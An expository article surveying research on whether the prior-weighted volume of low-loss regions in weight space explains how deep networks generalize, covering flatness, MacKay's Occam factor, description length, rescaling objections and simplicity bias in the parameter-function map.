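# Does the Volume of the Low-Loss Weight Region Predict How Well a Deep Network Generalizes?

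## The generalization gap and what weight-space volume means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds further weights, and applies a simple fixed operation to the results. In a ReLU network, the kind studied in most of this literature, that operation replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction. The weights completely determine the function. A network with N weights has an N-dimensional weight space, in which each point is one setting of all the weights, and training is a search for a good point.

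The search runs on a training set S, which consists of m inputs with their correct labels. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, the inputs are small pictures and the labels are ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. The training error is the fraction of S that the network labels wrongly. That fraction moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimize, so training works with a smoother quantity, the training loss, which also depends on how far off the scores are. Gradient descent starts from random weights w and repeats one small step many times:

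w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here L is the training loss, ∇L points in the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version commonly used in practice, estimates ∇L from a few training examples at a time.

People want a network that works on inputs outside S. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the relevant quantity as the probability of mislabelling a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so researchers hold back a test set and measure the test error on it. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network is accurate, since a network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets and has a gap near zero. The gap becomes informative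 once the training error is low, and when the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

### Why training error cannot pick the solution

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) turned this into a famous puzzle. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with every training label replaced by a random one. One of these, a small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is about what guessing gives. The generalization gap therefore grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90, while the architecture and training procedure stayed the same.

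A network trained on random labels has poor test accuracy because there was no pattern to learn, but its ability to fit those labels is a problem for the classical explanation of generalization. Classical learning theory explains small gaps by limited flexibility. If a class of functions cannot fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. These networks can fit arbitrary labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, this does not refute the classical theorems. The theorems offer no guarantee here because their conditions are not met, so the good test accuracy on true labels still needs an explanation.

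In the same 2016 paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. If n includes both the training and test images, some setting of the weights labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, while another labels all of them correctly. Both settings have zero training error, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

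Yet gradient descent usually arrives at something much closer to the second. Many researchers believe this happens because gradient descent has an implicit bias toward solutions that generalize; *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys that work. According to the volume proposal, the reason is instead that good settings take up far more of weight space than bad ones. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) supported this view with guess and check, which draws whole weight settings at random until one fits the training data.

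### Four quantities under one name

"Room" needs a measure, and ordinary geometric volume will not do. If some pixel is blank in every image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing anything, so the region of well-fitting settings stretches to infinity. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ran into such regions in real networks. (Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network causes the same trouble.)

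The solution is to measure volume under a prior, a probability distribution p(w) over weight settings. The whole space then has volume 1, and each region's volume is its probability under the prior. The usual prior is the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, often a bell curve centred on zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) uses a uniform distribution over a box in which every weight lies between −M and M. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) allows each weight only the values −1 and +1, so a region's volume is the fraction of the 2^N possible networks it contains.

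The choice of prior can matter enormously. Doubling M reduces a fixed region's share of the box to 1/2^N of what it was. However, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work reporting that, for ReLU networks, the volume of a whole function depends only weakly on the exact prior, within reason. Even so, comparing two volumes requires knowing the prior used for each.

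For a given prior, the literature uses "volume" to mean four different things. In the formulas below, I(…) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The **fitting volume** is the probability that a single random draw fits the whole training set:

P(S) = ∫ I(w fits S) p(w) dw

"Fits" can mean zero training error or a training loss below some threshold. When fitting is all-or-nothing, statisticians call the volume the marginal likelihood, or evidence.

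The **function volume** is the probability that a random draw computes one particular function f:

P(f) = ∫ I(w computes f) p(w) dw

In practice, Mingard and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives to a fixed list of training and test inputs, as do Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*. Two networks then count as the same function if they agree on every input in the list. Adding up P(f) over all the functions that fit S gives P(S). For any such function, the ratio P(f)/P(S) is the probability of having drawn f given that the drawn function fits S, which Bayesian statistics calls the posterior probability of f.

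The **local volume** belongs to one trained network, at the point w₀:

V(w₀) = ∫ I(C(w₀ + t(w − w₀)) < ε for every t from 0 to 1) p(w) dw

C is a cost function and ε is a threshold. The formula defines the set of points that can be reached from w₀ in a straight line along which the cost stays below ε. Scherlis and Belrose use two cost functions, the loss and the KL divergence, which measures how far a network's output probabilities have moved from those of the network at w₀.

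V(w₀) is not an estimate of P(f) for the function that w₀ computes. When the cost is the loss, the neighbourhood can include networks that make different predictions on the test images. It also excludes every distant point in weight space that computes the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, gives an identical function at a different point.

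The **density of states** takes its name from statistical physics, where it counts the arrangements of a system at each energy. Here it gives the volume at each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

g(A, Q) = ∫ I(w has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q) p(w) dw

Summing g over all Q at perfect training accuracy gives P(S), so the density of states is the fitting volume divided up by test accuracy. It is the only one of the four defined using the correct test labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use training loss instead of training accuracy in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, and define entropy as the logarithm of the volume.

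Nearly everyone reports the logarithm of volume because the raw numbers are extremely large or small. Scaling the width of an N-dimensional region by a factor c multiplies its volume by c^N. Making a region in the weight space of that small Inception network 1% wider in every direction therefore multiplies its volume by about 10^7,100. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw would land in the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, which are all that some methods can estimate. For instance, the sampling procedure of Pakman and colleagues determines log g only up to an unknown constant, which is enough to compare two test accuracies but not to find P(S).

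### A count by hand

Suppose someone draws 1,000,000 weight settings from the prior. Of these, 100 fit the training set, and 80 of the 100 reach at least 90% accuracy on the test set.

| Quantity | Estimate | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting volume P(S) | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 | −4.00 |
| Density of states: fits, test accuracy 90% or more | 80 / 1,000,000 = 0.00008 | −4.10 |
| Density of states: fits, test accuracy below 90% | 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 | −4.70 |
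| Function volume P(f) | none yet | – |
| Local volume V(w₀) | none | – |

The ratio 80/100 estimates the share of the fitting volume occupied by networks with at least 90% test accuracy, which is also the chance that guess and check returns such a network. With 100 fitting draws, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

Estimating a function volume requires comparing the fitting networks' predictions item by item. If 30 of the 80 agree on every input, that function has P(f) ≈ 30/1,000,000, and its posterior probability is 30/100. But the 80 could equally be 80 different functions that make different mistakes. Estimating the local volume requires a separate experiment that starts from one network, moves its weights in many directions, and records how far they can move while the cost stays below the threshold.

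This method would not work for a real network and training set, because P(S) is far too small for any feasible number of draws to produce a single fit. The definitions still apply, but P(S) is much harder to estimate.

### Three questions about volume

In the count, most fitting weights generalize if 90% is the standard. The volume hypothesis, as stated in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), is that among settings that fit the training data, weighted by the prior, those that generalize well have much more volume than those that do not. The hypothesis makes no reference to an optimizer. Madhow and Wang prove a version of it for the case where a small network reproduces the true, noise-free labels. A larger network with randomly drawn weights that fit the training data then errs by more than a set tolerance on only a small fraction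 of new inputs. The bound on that fraction is the product of both networks' widths and depths divided by the number of training examples, up to logarithmic factors and constants. It holds because the larger network can reproduce the small one in an enormous number of ways, which together far outweigh the bad fits.

Whether a network generalizes depends on the new data. If the labels are random, no network generalizes, whatever its weight space looks like. Pakman and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that volume is a basic explanation of generalization. They think good solutions occupy a large volume because randomly drawn networks tend to compute simple functions.

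Whether gradient descent finds solutions in proportion to their volume is a separate question. Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing P(f)/P(S) with P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at function f with zero training error. They found that the two correlate closely, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version of the claim, that training draws weights exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. They defend a looser version, in which the chance of reaching each separate low-loss region is proportional to its volume, but this proportionality can fail within a region.

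Then there is the practical question of whether the measured volume of a network ranks or bounds its gap. For bounding there is a theorem, which Zhang, Reid and colleagues trace to work by David McAllester in 1998. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every function f with zero training error satisfies

test error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

For the function above, with P(f) ≈ 0.00003, the bound with 100 training examples and δ = 0.05 is (10.4 + 3.0)/100, or about 13%. For a function with P(f) = 10^−1,000, the bound stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, until the training set passes roughly 2,300 examples. A large volume guarantees a small gap, but a function with a tiny volume can still get a perfect test score. Only experiments can show whether volume ranks networks by how well they generalize.

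These questions can have different answers. If the 80 good draws in the count above compute 80 different functions, while the 20 bad draws all compute the same one, then most fitting weights generalize, but the bad function has by far the largest estimated volume and would rank first. If instead the 80 draws with different functions are bad and the 20 that share a function are good, the function with the largest estimated volume generalizes, but most fitting weights do not.

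We also can't infer from the 80% what gradient descent will find. It could favour the other 20%, or reach excellent solutions so rare that a million random draws would not include one. In an experiment by Pakman and colleagues with 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical fitting setting of one network scored 28.5% on the test set, while gradient descent averaged 58.7%. An optimizer that sampled fitting settings by volume would have stayed near the lower figure. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in one simplified kind of network that is wide enough, randomly drawn settings that fit the training data generalize no better than settings drawn without regard to that data.

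Authors use the name "volume hypothesis" for different questions in this list, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. Alexander and colleagues use it for the first, as do Pakman and colleagues. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses it mainly for the second, the claim that gradient descent favours large regions, and treats the link between a region's flatness and its generalization gap as a separate hypothesis. The paper separates the two because, in its image experiments, gradient descent on a small dataset found the larger regions, but smaller regions, which it reached only with more data, generalized far better.

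## Early arguments that larger volume means a simpler network, 1990 to 2017

The volume proposal comes from statistical physics, which describes a gas by counting the possible arrangements of its molecules instead of following individual molecules. In the late 1980s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories began to treat neural networks the same way. In *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, Denker and Wittner (1988) asked readers to imagine a very large number of copies of one network, each with different, fixed weights. Learning consists of eliminating every copy that gets a training example wrong, so the remaining copies all fit the training set.

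Denker and Wittner grouped the copies by the function they compute and counted the functions. If the inputs are strings of b bits and the answer is yes or no, there are 2^b inputs and 2^(2^b) possible functions. On average, a training example rules out at most half of the remaining functions. An architecture that can compute every function therefore needs all 2^b examples before only one function is left, and by then no unseen inputs remain. If the architecture can compute only 2^(S₀) functions, about S₀ examples are enough. They advised building networks no more general than necessary.

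That advice is hard to reconcile with the 2016 finding that image networks able to memorize random labels still generalized when trained on true ones. The argument's weak step is counting every function once. If some functions take up far more weight space than others, a few of them can account for nearly all the surviving copies long before the other functions have dropped out.

In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) used a computer to enumerate all the networks in a small problem with binary inputs and weights that could take only two values. As the training set grew, they recorded the entropy and average generalization ability of the networks that still fit it. The resulting learning curve depended only on how generalization ability was distributed over the networks before training.

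### How fast the volume shrinks

A short derivation explains that result. Take a training set S and one further labelled example z. The settings that fit both are those that fit S and also label z correctly, so

P(S ∪ {z}) = ∫ I(w fits S) I(w fits z) p(w) dw

Dividing by P(S) turns the right-hand side into an average over the settings that fit S:

P(S ∪ {z}) / P(S) = probability that w labels z correctly, given that w fits S

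The left-hand side is the fraction of the volume fitting S that also fits one more example, z. The right-hand side is the accuracy on z of a network drawn at random from those that fit S. Averaged over fresh examples, this accuracy is the expected test accuracy of such a network. One minus that average is the expected generalization gap, since the training error is zero. The identity is exact for any architecture, prior and data, but it assumes random draws from the prior, so it applies to gradient descent only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like random drawing.

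Suppose one more example typically shrinks model A's fitting volume from 10^−6 to 9.5 × 10^−7, and model B's from 10^−9 to 9.8 × 10^−10. Random fitting networks are then 95% accurate for A and 98% accurate for B. Model B has a thousandth of A's fitting volume and less than half its test error. The size of P(S) therefore can't be used to rank two models by their gaps, because the gap depends on how fast P(S) is falling proportionally.

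P(S) is a record of past accuracy. The volume is 1 before any data arrive, and each example multiplies it by a survival fraction, so

P(S) = a₁ × a₂ × … × a_m

where aᵢ is the probability that a random network fitting the first i − 1 examples gets the next one right. If A and B have each seen 100 examples, the geometric mean of these accuracies is 87% for A and 81% for B. B did worse along the way and is better now, as can happen when a flexible model has to eliminate many functions before it settles.

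The product also limits the total number of mistakes. If a learner predicts each label using a fresh random network that fits all the earlier examples, its expected number of mistakes on example i is 1 − aᵢ, which is never more than ln(1/aᵢ). Adding these up gives at most ln(1/P(S)) expected mistakes over the whole sequence, or 13.8 for A and 20.7 for B. In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues prove a tighter bound for the case where the true function is drawn from the learner's prior. The expected number of mistakes is then at most half the average of log₂(1/P(S)), which would be about 10 for a typical volume of 10^−6.

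Classical bounds cover the worst function that fits the data. The early volume arguments were meant to avoid this worst case by covering the average function that fits. Haussler and colleagues consider classifiers that divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary through the origin, with inputs and classifiers both spread evenly over all directions. When the number of examples, m, is much larger than d, they calculate an error of about 0.62d/m for a classifier chosen at random from those that fit the data. Their general bound for a class of this complexity is 2d/m. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the calculated error is about 0.62% and the general bound is 2%.

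The same reasoning shows how good networks can fill the low-loss region without being common. Let g(w) be the fraction of all inputs that w labels correctly. A network with accuracy g survives m random examples with probability g^m, so the average fitting volume is the prior average of g^m, and the expected test accuracy is roughly

G_m ≈ E[g^(m+1)] / E[g^m]

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratios, which physicists call the annealed approximation. It contains only the prior distribution of g, consistent with the dependence that Schwartz and colleagues found.

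Suppose that one network in a million is right on 99% of inputs and all the others are right on half.

| Training examples | Fitting volume, 50% networks | Fitting volume, 99% networks | Expected test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^−6 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 9.0 × 10^−7 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 8.2 × 10^−7 | 72.6% |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 7.4 × 10^−7 | 98.9% |

The good networks never occupy more than a millionth of weight space. They come to fill most of the remaining volume because each example rules out half of the other networks but only 1% of the good ones. A much smaller initial share would only delay this. With a share of 10^−1,000, it would take about 3,400 examples. Whether the volume hypothesis holds thus depends on the size of the training set as well as on the network.

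Levin, Tishby and Solla (1989), in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks*, replaced all-or-nothing fitting with a gradual version. They used the Gibbs distribution from physics, which gives each weight setting a probability proportional to p(w) e^(−βE(w)), where E(w) is the total training error and β sets how heavily errors count. As β grows without limit, only the best-fitting settings keep any probability, which recovers the elimination process. From this distribution they computed the probability of predicting a new example correctly. In their 1990 paper of the same title, they reported that this probability correlates highly with generalization measured outside the training set.

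The theory treats training as random drawing, so it needed a test against real training. Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, rederived the theory without physics and tried it on a network of 20 units, each at a point on a line. Training repeatedly moves the nearest unit toward an example, until the units are concentrated where the data are dense. For networks trained on 40 examples to an error of 0.01, the theory predicted an error of about 0.017 on the full distribution. They ran 5,000 training trials over a range of target errors and judged the predictions "qualitatively correct". Skewing the prior away from the true distribution changed the height of the predicted learning curve but hardly moved the point where it levelled off, at about two examples per unit. Bilbro and Van den Bout had no experience with problems of more than about 50 weights.

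### MacKay's Occam factor

The integral that defines P(S) was hard to compute for larger networks. In his 1992 papers, David MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature.

Instead of asking whether w fits, let each setting count in proportion to e^(−mL(w)), where mL is the training loss added up over all m examples. With the standard classification loss, this factor is the probability that the network assigns to the correct training labels. The gradual version of the fitting volume is then

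P(S) = ∫ e^(−mL(w)) p(w) dw = ∫ e^(−E(w)) dw,  with E(w) = mL(w) − ln p(w)

Let w* be the minimum of E. The slope there is zero, so nearby

E(w) ≈ E(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ A (w − w*)

where A is the Hessian of E at w*. What remains is the integral of an N-dimensional bell curve, which has a known value:

P(S) ≈ e^(−mL(w*)) × [ p(w*) (2π)^(N/2) / √det A ]

The part outside the brackets measures how well the best setting fits. The part inside is the Occam factor, named after the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. In logarithms,

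ln P(S) ≈ −mL(w*) + ln p(w*) + (N/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det A

The determinant of A is the product of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures in N perpendicular directions. A direction with curvature λ contributes a width of √(2π/λ). The product of these widths is the volume of the low-loss region around w*, and multiplying that volume by p(w*) gives the region's share of the prior. Sharp minima have large eigenvalues and therefore small Occam factors.

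If a single weight could lie anywhere in a range of 20, and the data constrain it with a curvature of 100, its width is 0.25 and its Occam factor is 0.25/20, or about 0.0125. Adding this weight to a model raises P(S) only if it makes the training labels at least 80 times as probable. The integral therefore penalizes extra weights without a separate penalty term.

The approximation can go wrong in two ways for a neural network. First, it measures only one peak, while a hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100! (about 10^158) equivalent peaks, one for each ordering of the neurons. This matters little when comparing solutions within one architecture, but more when comparing architectures. The second problem is worse: a direction with zero curvature has infinite width. A bell-curve prior with variance σ² fixes this by adding 1/σ² to each eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef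 and Avron, 2025) accordingly describes MacKay's quantity as a regularized log determinant of the Hessian. With this fix, the result depends on σ in every direction that the data don't constrain. The Occam factor is also part of an estimate of P(S), so, as in the comparison of models A and B, a model with a lower value can have the smaller gap.

### Wide regions need fewer bits

Another argument for volume came from information theory. Zhang and colleagues trace the popular link between flat minima and generalization to Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993 and to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, who relied on the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best model of the data is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data's departures from it.

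Imagine a sender who has the training images with their labels, and a receiver who has only the images. The sender could transmit the labels one by one, or could transmit the weights of a network that reproduces them, plus a list of corrections. The weights don't have to be exact. If a weight must lie in a range of width R, and any value within an interval of width Δ works equally well, then log₂(R/Δ) bits are enough to pick out the interval. For a whole network, the cost is

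Σᵢ log₂(Rᵢ/Δᵢ) = −log₂( Πᵢ Δᵢ/Rᵢ )

The product on the right is the fraction of the allowed box that the low-loss region fills. The message length for the weights is thus minus the logarithm of the local volume, so making the region twice as wide in one direction saves one bit.

Short messages matter for generalization because there are few of them. At most 2^k functions can be described by a message of exactly k bits. Any one function with a test error of ε fits m random examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The probability that at least one k-bit function with that error fits them all is therefore at most 2^k · exp(−εm), which becomes negligible once m is well above (k ln 2)/ε. McAllester's bound with P(f) = 2^−k is the same calculation, and later PAC-Bayes bounds extend it from single functions to whole regions of weight space.

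The acceptable values of real weights don't form neat intervals, so Hinton and van Camp measure the weights' description length by the KL divergence between a distribution over acceptable weights and the prior. When that distribution is the prior restricted to a region R, the divergence equals ln(1/P(R)), which is again the negative log volume. The Occam factor estimates the same volume by approximating the region with a Gaussian.

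The description-length argument can guarantee generalization only if the weights take fewer bits to describe than the training labels, which is a demanding condition. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits to send directly. To beat that, the small Inception network must use less than about 0.1 bits on average for each of its 1.6 million weights, so each weight's interval must typically cover at least 93% of the allowed range. Unless most weights hardly matter, the argument shows only that, among solutions that fit equally well, the one in the wider region has the shorter description.

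### Networks made to generalize badly

An ordering is testable only if there are bad solutions to compare with good ones, and ordinary training almost never produces bad ones. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, found a way to make them. They added an attack set, consisting of further images that all carried wrong labels, and minimized

L_train(w) + γ L_attack(w)

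A large enough network can fit both the real training set and the attack set. It reaches about 100% accuracy on the real training set but does poorly on test images. Varying γ and the size of the attack set produces a range of intermediate test accuracies. Later researchers call such networks poisoned and measure the volume around them directly.

Wu and colleagues had to estimate volume from the Hessian alone. They trained a small network of 3,781 weights on the first 512 training images of MNIST (handwritten digits) or SVHN (house numbers) and used the rest as the attack set. At each solution, they computed the Hessian's eigenvalues and added up the logarithms of the k largest. This sum is the log determinant in the Occam factor without the small eigenvalues. They trained ResNet-32, an image network with about half a million weights, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the others for the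 attack. Finding its Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation, so they estimated the Hessian's overall size from how much the gradient changed along 100 random directions.

In both cases, the solutions with poor test accuracy were much sharper. Over thousands of dimensions, such differences in curvature imply volumes that differ by an exponentially large factor. The relationship had some scatter, though, and the eigenvalue measure was almost useless for telling apart solutions of similar test accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, but they were more interested in why training doesn't produce networks that do no better than chance than in why one network scores 97% and another 98%. They also found that most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were negative, which fits poorly with any estimate that assumes a bell-shaped peak.

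From these results they conjectured that good solutions dominate by volume. Their volume, however, is a fifth quantity to add to the four defined earlier. It is the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends at a given solution, and it includes points with very high loss. In symbols, with B for basin, the conjecture is

Vol(B_bad) / Vol(B_good) ≈ 0

To support this, they trained networks from four different random distributions of starting weights, six times each. LeNet, a small digit classifier, reached about 99% test accuracy on MNIST from all four, and ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 79.1% to 84.6%. To check whether the randomness of SGD was responsible for these results, they trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images with both SGD and gradient descent on the full training set. SGD did better by at most 1.5 percentage points across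 three networks, far too little to explain the difference between a network that generalizes well and one that only guesses.

These runs are not independent evidence for the conjecture, because if nearly every random start ends at a good solution, good basins contain nearly all the starting probability by definition. The conjecture therefore restates the observation it was meant to explain. The Hessian measurements are independent, but they are evidence about basin size only if basins with flat bottoms tend to be large. Wu and colleagues assume that they often are, and say that a better, non-local measure is needed.

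Wu and colleagues' theory for two-layer networks has a similar gap. They measure a function's complexity by how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input, squared and averaged over inputs. For ReLU networks, they prove that twice this quantity is at most the squared size of the Hessian with respect to the hidden neurons' biases (the constants added before the ReLU), plus the fourth power of the size of the first layer's weights, up to sampling error. So if the first-layer weights are small, a complex function must lie in a sharp region of the loss surface. They also conclude that simple functions lie in flat regions, but this doesn't follow, because the inequality allows a simple function to lie in a sharp region too.

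### Flat and sharp versions of one function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had proved a few months earlier, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, that a network that computes a simple function can be at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. Their proof uses the fact that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying all the first-layer weights by α > 0 and dividing the second-layer weights by α doesn't change any output. The test error therefore stays the same, but the rescaling moves the weights to a point where the loss has a different shape.

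The smallest example has two weights and no ReLU. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its one training example has input 1 and correct answer 1. The loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2

Every point (a, 1/a) has zero loss and computes the same function, which returns its input unchanged. At such a point the Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/a² | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | a² |

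The Hessian's determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero, in the direction along the curve of solutions. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the sum of the diagonal entries, a² + 1/a², which is 2 at a = 1 and about 100 at a = 10. The solution at (10, 0.1) is about fifty times as sharp as the one at (1, 1), even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

Dinh and colleagues prove that whenever the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, some rescaling makes its largest eigenvalue exceed any chosen number. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had called a minimum flat if it belonged to a large connected region of weight settings over which the error barely changes. Dinh and colleagues also prove that this region has infinite unweighted volume for every minimum in which neither layer is entirely zero. By this measure all such minima are equally flat, so flatness can't distinguish good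 minima from bad ones.

The two-weight example shows why. Allow the loss to rise to 0.005, so that w₁w₂ may lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given positive w₁, the acceptable values of w₂ form an interval of length 0.2/w₁. Between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, the acceptable area is

∫ (0.2/w₁) dw₁ = 0.2 ln 10 ≈ 0.46

Between 10 and 100 there is another 0.46, and each further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. The proof for larger networks starts with a small low-loss box around the minimum and rescales it by multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this changes the box's volume by a factor of α^(n₁−n₂). In a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, making the first layer's weights 1% larger in this way multiplies the volume by about 10^334. If the layers have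 the same number of weights, as in the two-weight example, rescaling produces infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume.

A prior makes the region's volume finite. If w₁ and w₂ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the region 0.9 < w₁w₂ < 1.1 has a probability of about 2.7%, including the branch where both weights are negative. The far ends of the region carry almost no probability. The prior also protects the description-length argument from part of the objection. Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence used by Hinton and van Camp doesn't change when the same weights are described in different coordinates, whereas flatness does. Later authors kept the width of the region but dropped the prior, which left their arguments open to the objection.

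Even with a prior, the local volume depends on the starting point. With the loss as the cost and the same threshold of 0.005, the neighbourhood that straight lines can reach from (1, 1) has a probability of about 1%. Straight lines from (10, 0.1) reach no point with w₁ below 4.4, and a value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4.4 only about five times in a million. The two local volumes therefore differ by a factor of more than a thousand, although the two networks compute the same function. The Occam factor has the same weakness because it also describes one neighbourhood.

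Rescaling does not change the fitting volume, the function volume or the density of states, because each is an integral over the whole weight space under a fixed prior. The 2.7% is the same whether training stops at (1, 1) or at (10, 0.1). Basins of attraction are an intermediate case. Each is a set of starting points under a fixed distribution, but rescaling a solution can move it into a different basin.

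How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether training reaches such lopsided solutions. Wu and colleagues replied that it usually doesn't, since networks start with weights near zero and end with small ones. Shoham and colleagues made a related point about weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling changes this penalty even though it leaves the function unchanged. In the two-weight example, the sum of squares at (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a², which equals the sharpness, so weight decay pushes the solution toward the flattest version of the function. Both replies defend flatness as a measure for networks trained in the usual way, but test error depends on the function, and flatness is still not a property of the function. Zhang and colleagues therefore regarded flatness as an imperfect local measure of P(f) and proposed using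 P(f) itself.

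## The volume of weights that compute the same function, 2018 to 2022

Wu and colleagues had found that solutions with poor test accuracy are much sharper than good ones. They conjectured that the poor solutions also take up far less of weight space, but did not explain why. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the reason in the map from a weight setting w to the function f that the network computes with those weights. They found that the function volumes P(f) differ by many orders of magnitude and that the largest belong to simple functions.

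### Counting functions of seven bits

They began with a problem small enough to sample directly. The network takes seven bits as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits, listing the outputs in a fixed order, describes a function completely. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions, and this network can represent almost all of them.

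To estimate P(f), they drew weights from the prior, wrote down the resulting string, and counted how often each string came up. Their largest sample had 10^10 draws. If all functions had the same volume, the chance of seeing even one string twice in that sample would be about 1.5 × 10^−19. In fact some strings came up again and again. Ranked from most to least common, the functions closely followed

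P(r) ≈ 1 / (r ln N), with N = 2^128

where r is a function's rank. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a language. It gives the most common function about 1.1% of weight space and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10^10 draws cannot register a probability below 10^−10. The part they could measure hardly changed when they replaced a normal prior with a uniform one or altered its variance.

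Under Zipf's law, each doubling of the rank adds 1/128 to the cumulative probability. The functions ranked between 2^100 and 2^101 therefore together occupy about 0.8% of weight space, nearly as much as the most common function alone. A randomly drawn network usually computes a rare function because there are so many rare functions.

Even so, the larger initial volume of the common functions makes learning possible. Suppose the true function has rank 2^20, which gives it a volume of about 2^−26.5, and the other functions agree with it on half of all inputs. Each training example then halves the total volume of the other functions but doesn't change the true function's volume. After about 27 examples, the true function has as much volume as all the other remaining functions combined. If every function had started with the same volume, this would take all 128 examples, as in Denker and Wittner's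 count.

### Why the common functions are simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity mainly by how well its string compresses. They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct phrases that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. Every high-probability function had low complexity. The same was true when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and by two measures of how easily the output changes when an input bit flips. Zhang and colleagues sampled the same kind of network and found that the constant functions, which output 0 for every input or 1 for every input, have the largest volume.

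Information theory gives a reason to expect this. Anyone who knows the architecture and the prior could in principle work out every P(f) and give the more probable functions shorter codewords. An efficient code of this kind spends about log₂(1/P(f)) bits on f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs f, can't be much more than that, because a program could consist of the codeword plus a fixed description of the network. Rearranging gives

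P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c doesn't depend on f. A function with a large volume must therefore be simple. Nobody can compute K(f) in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use the form 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), in which K̃ is a practical measure such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend only on the network.

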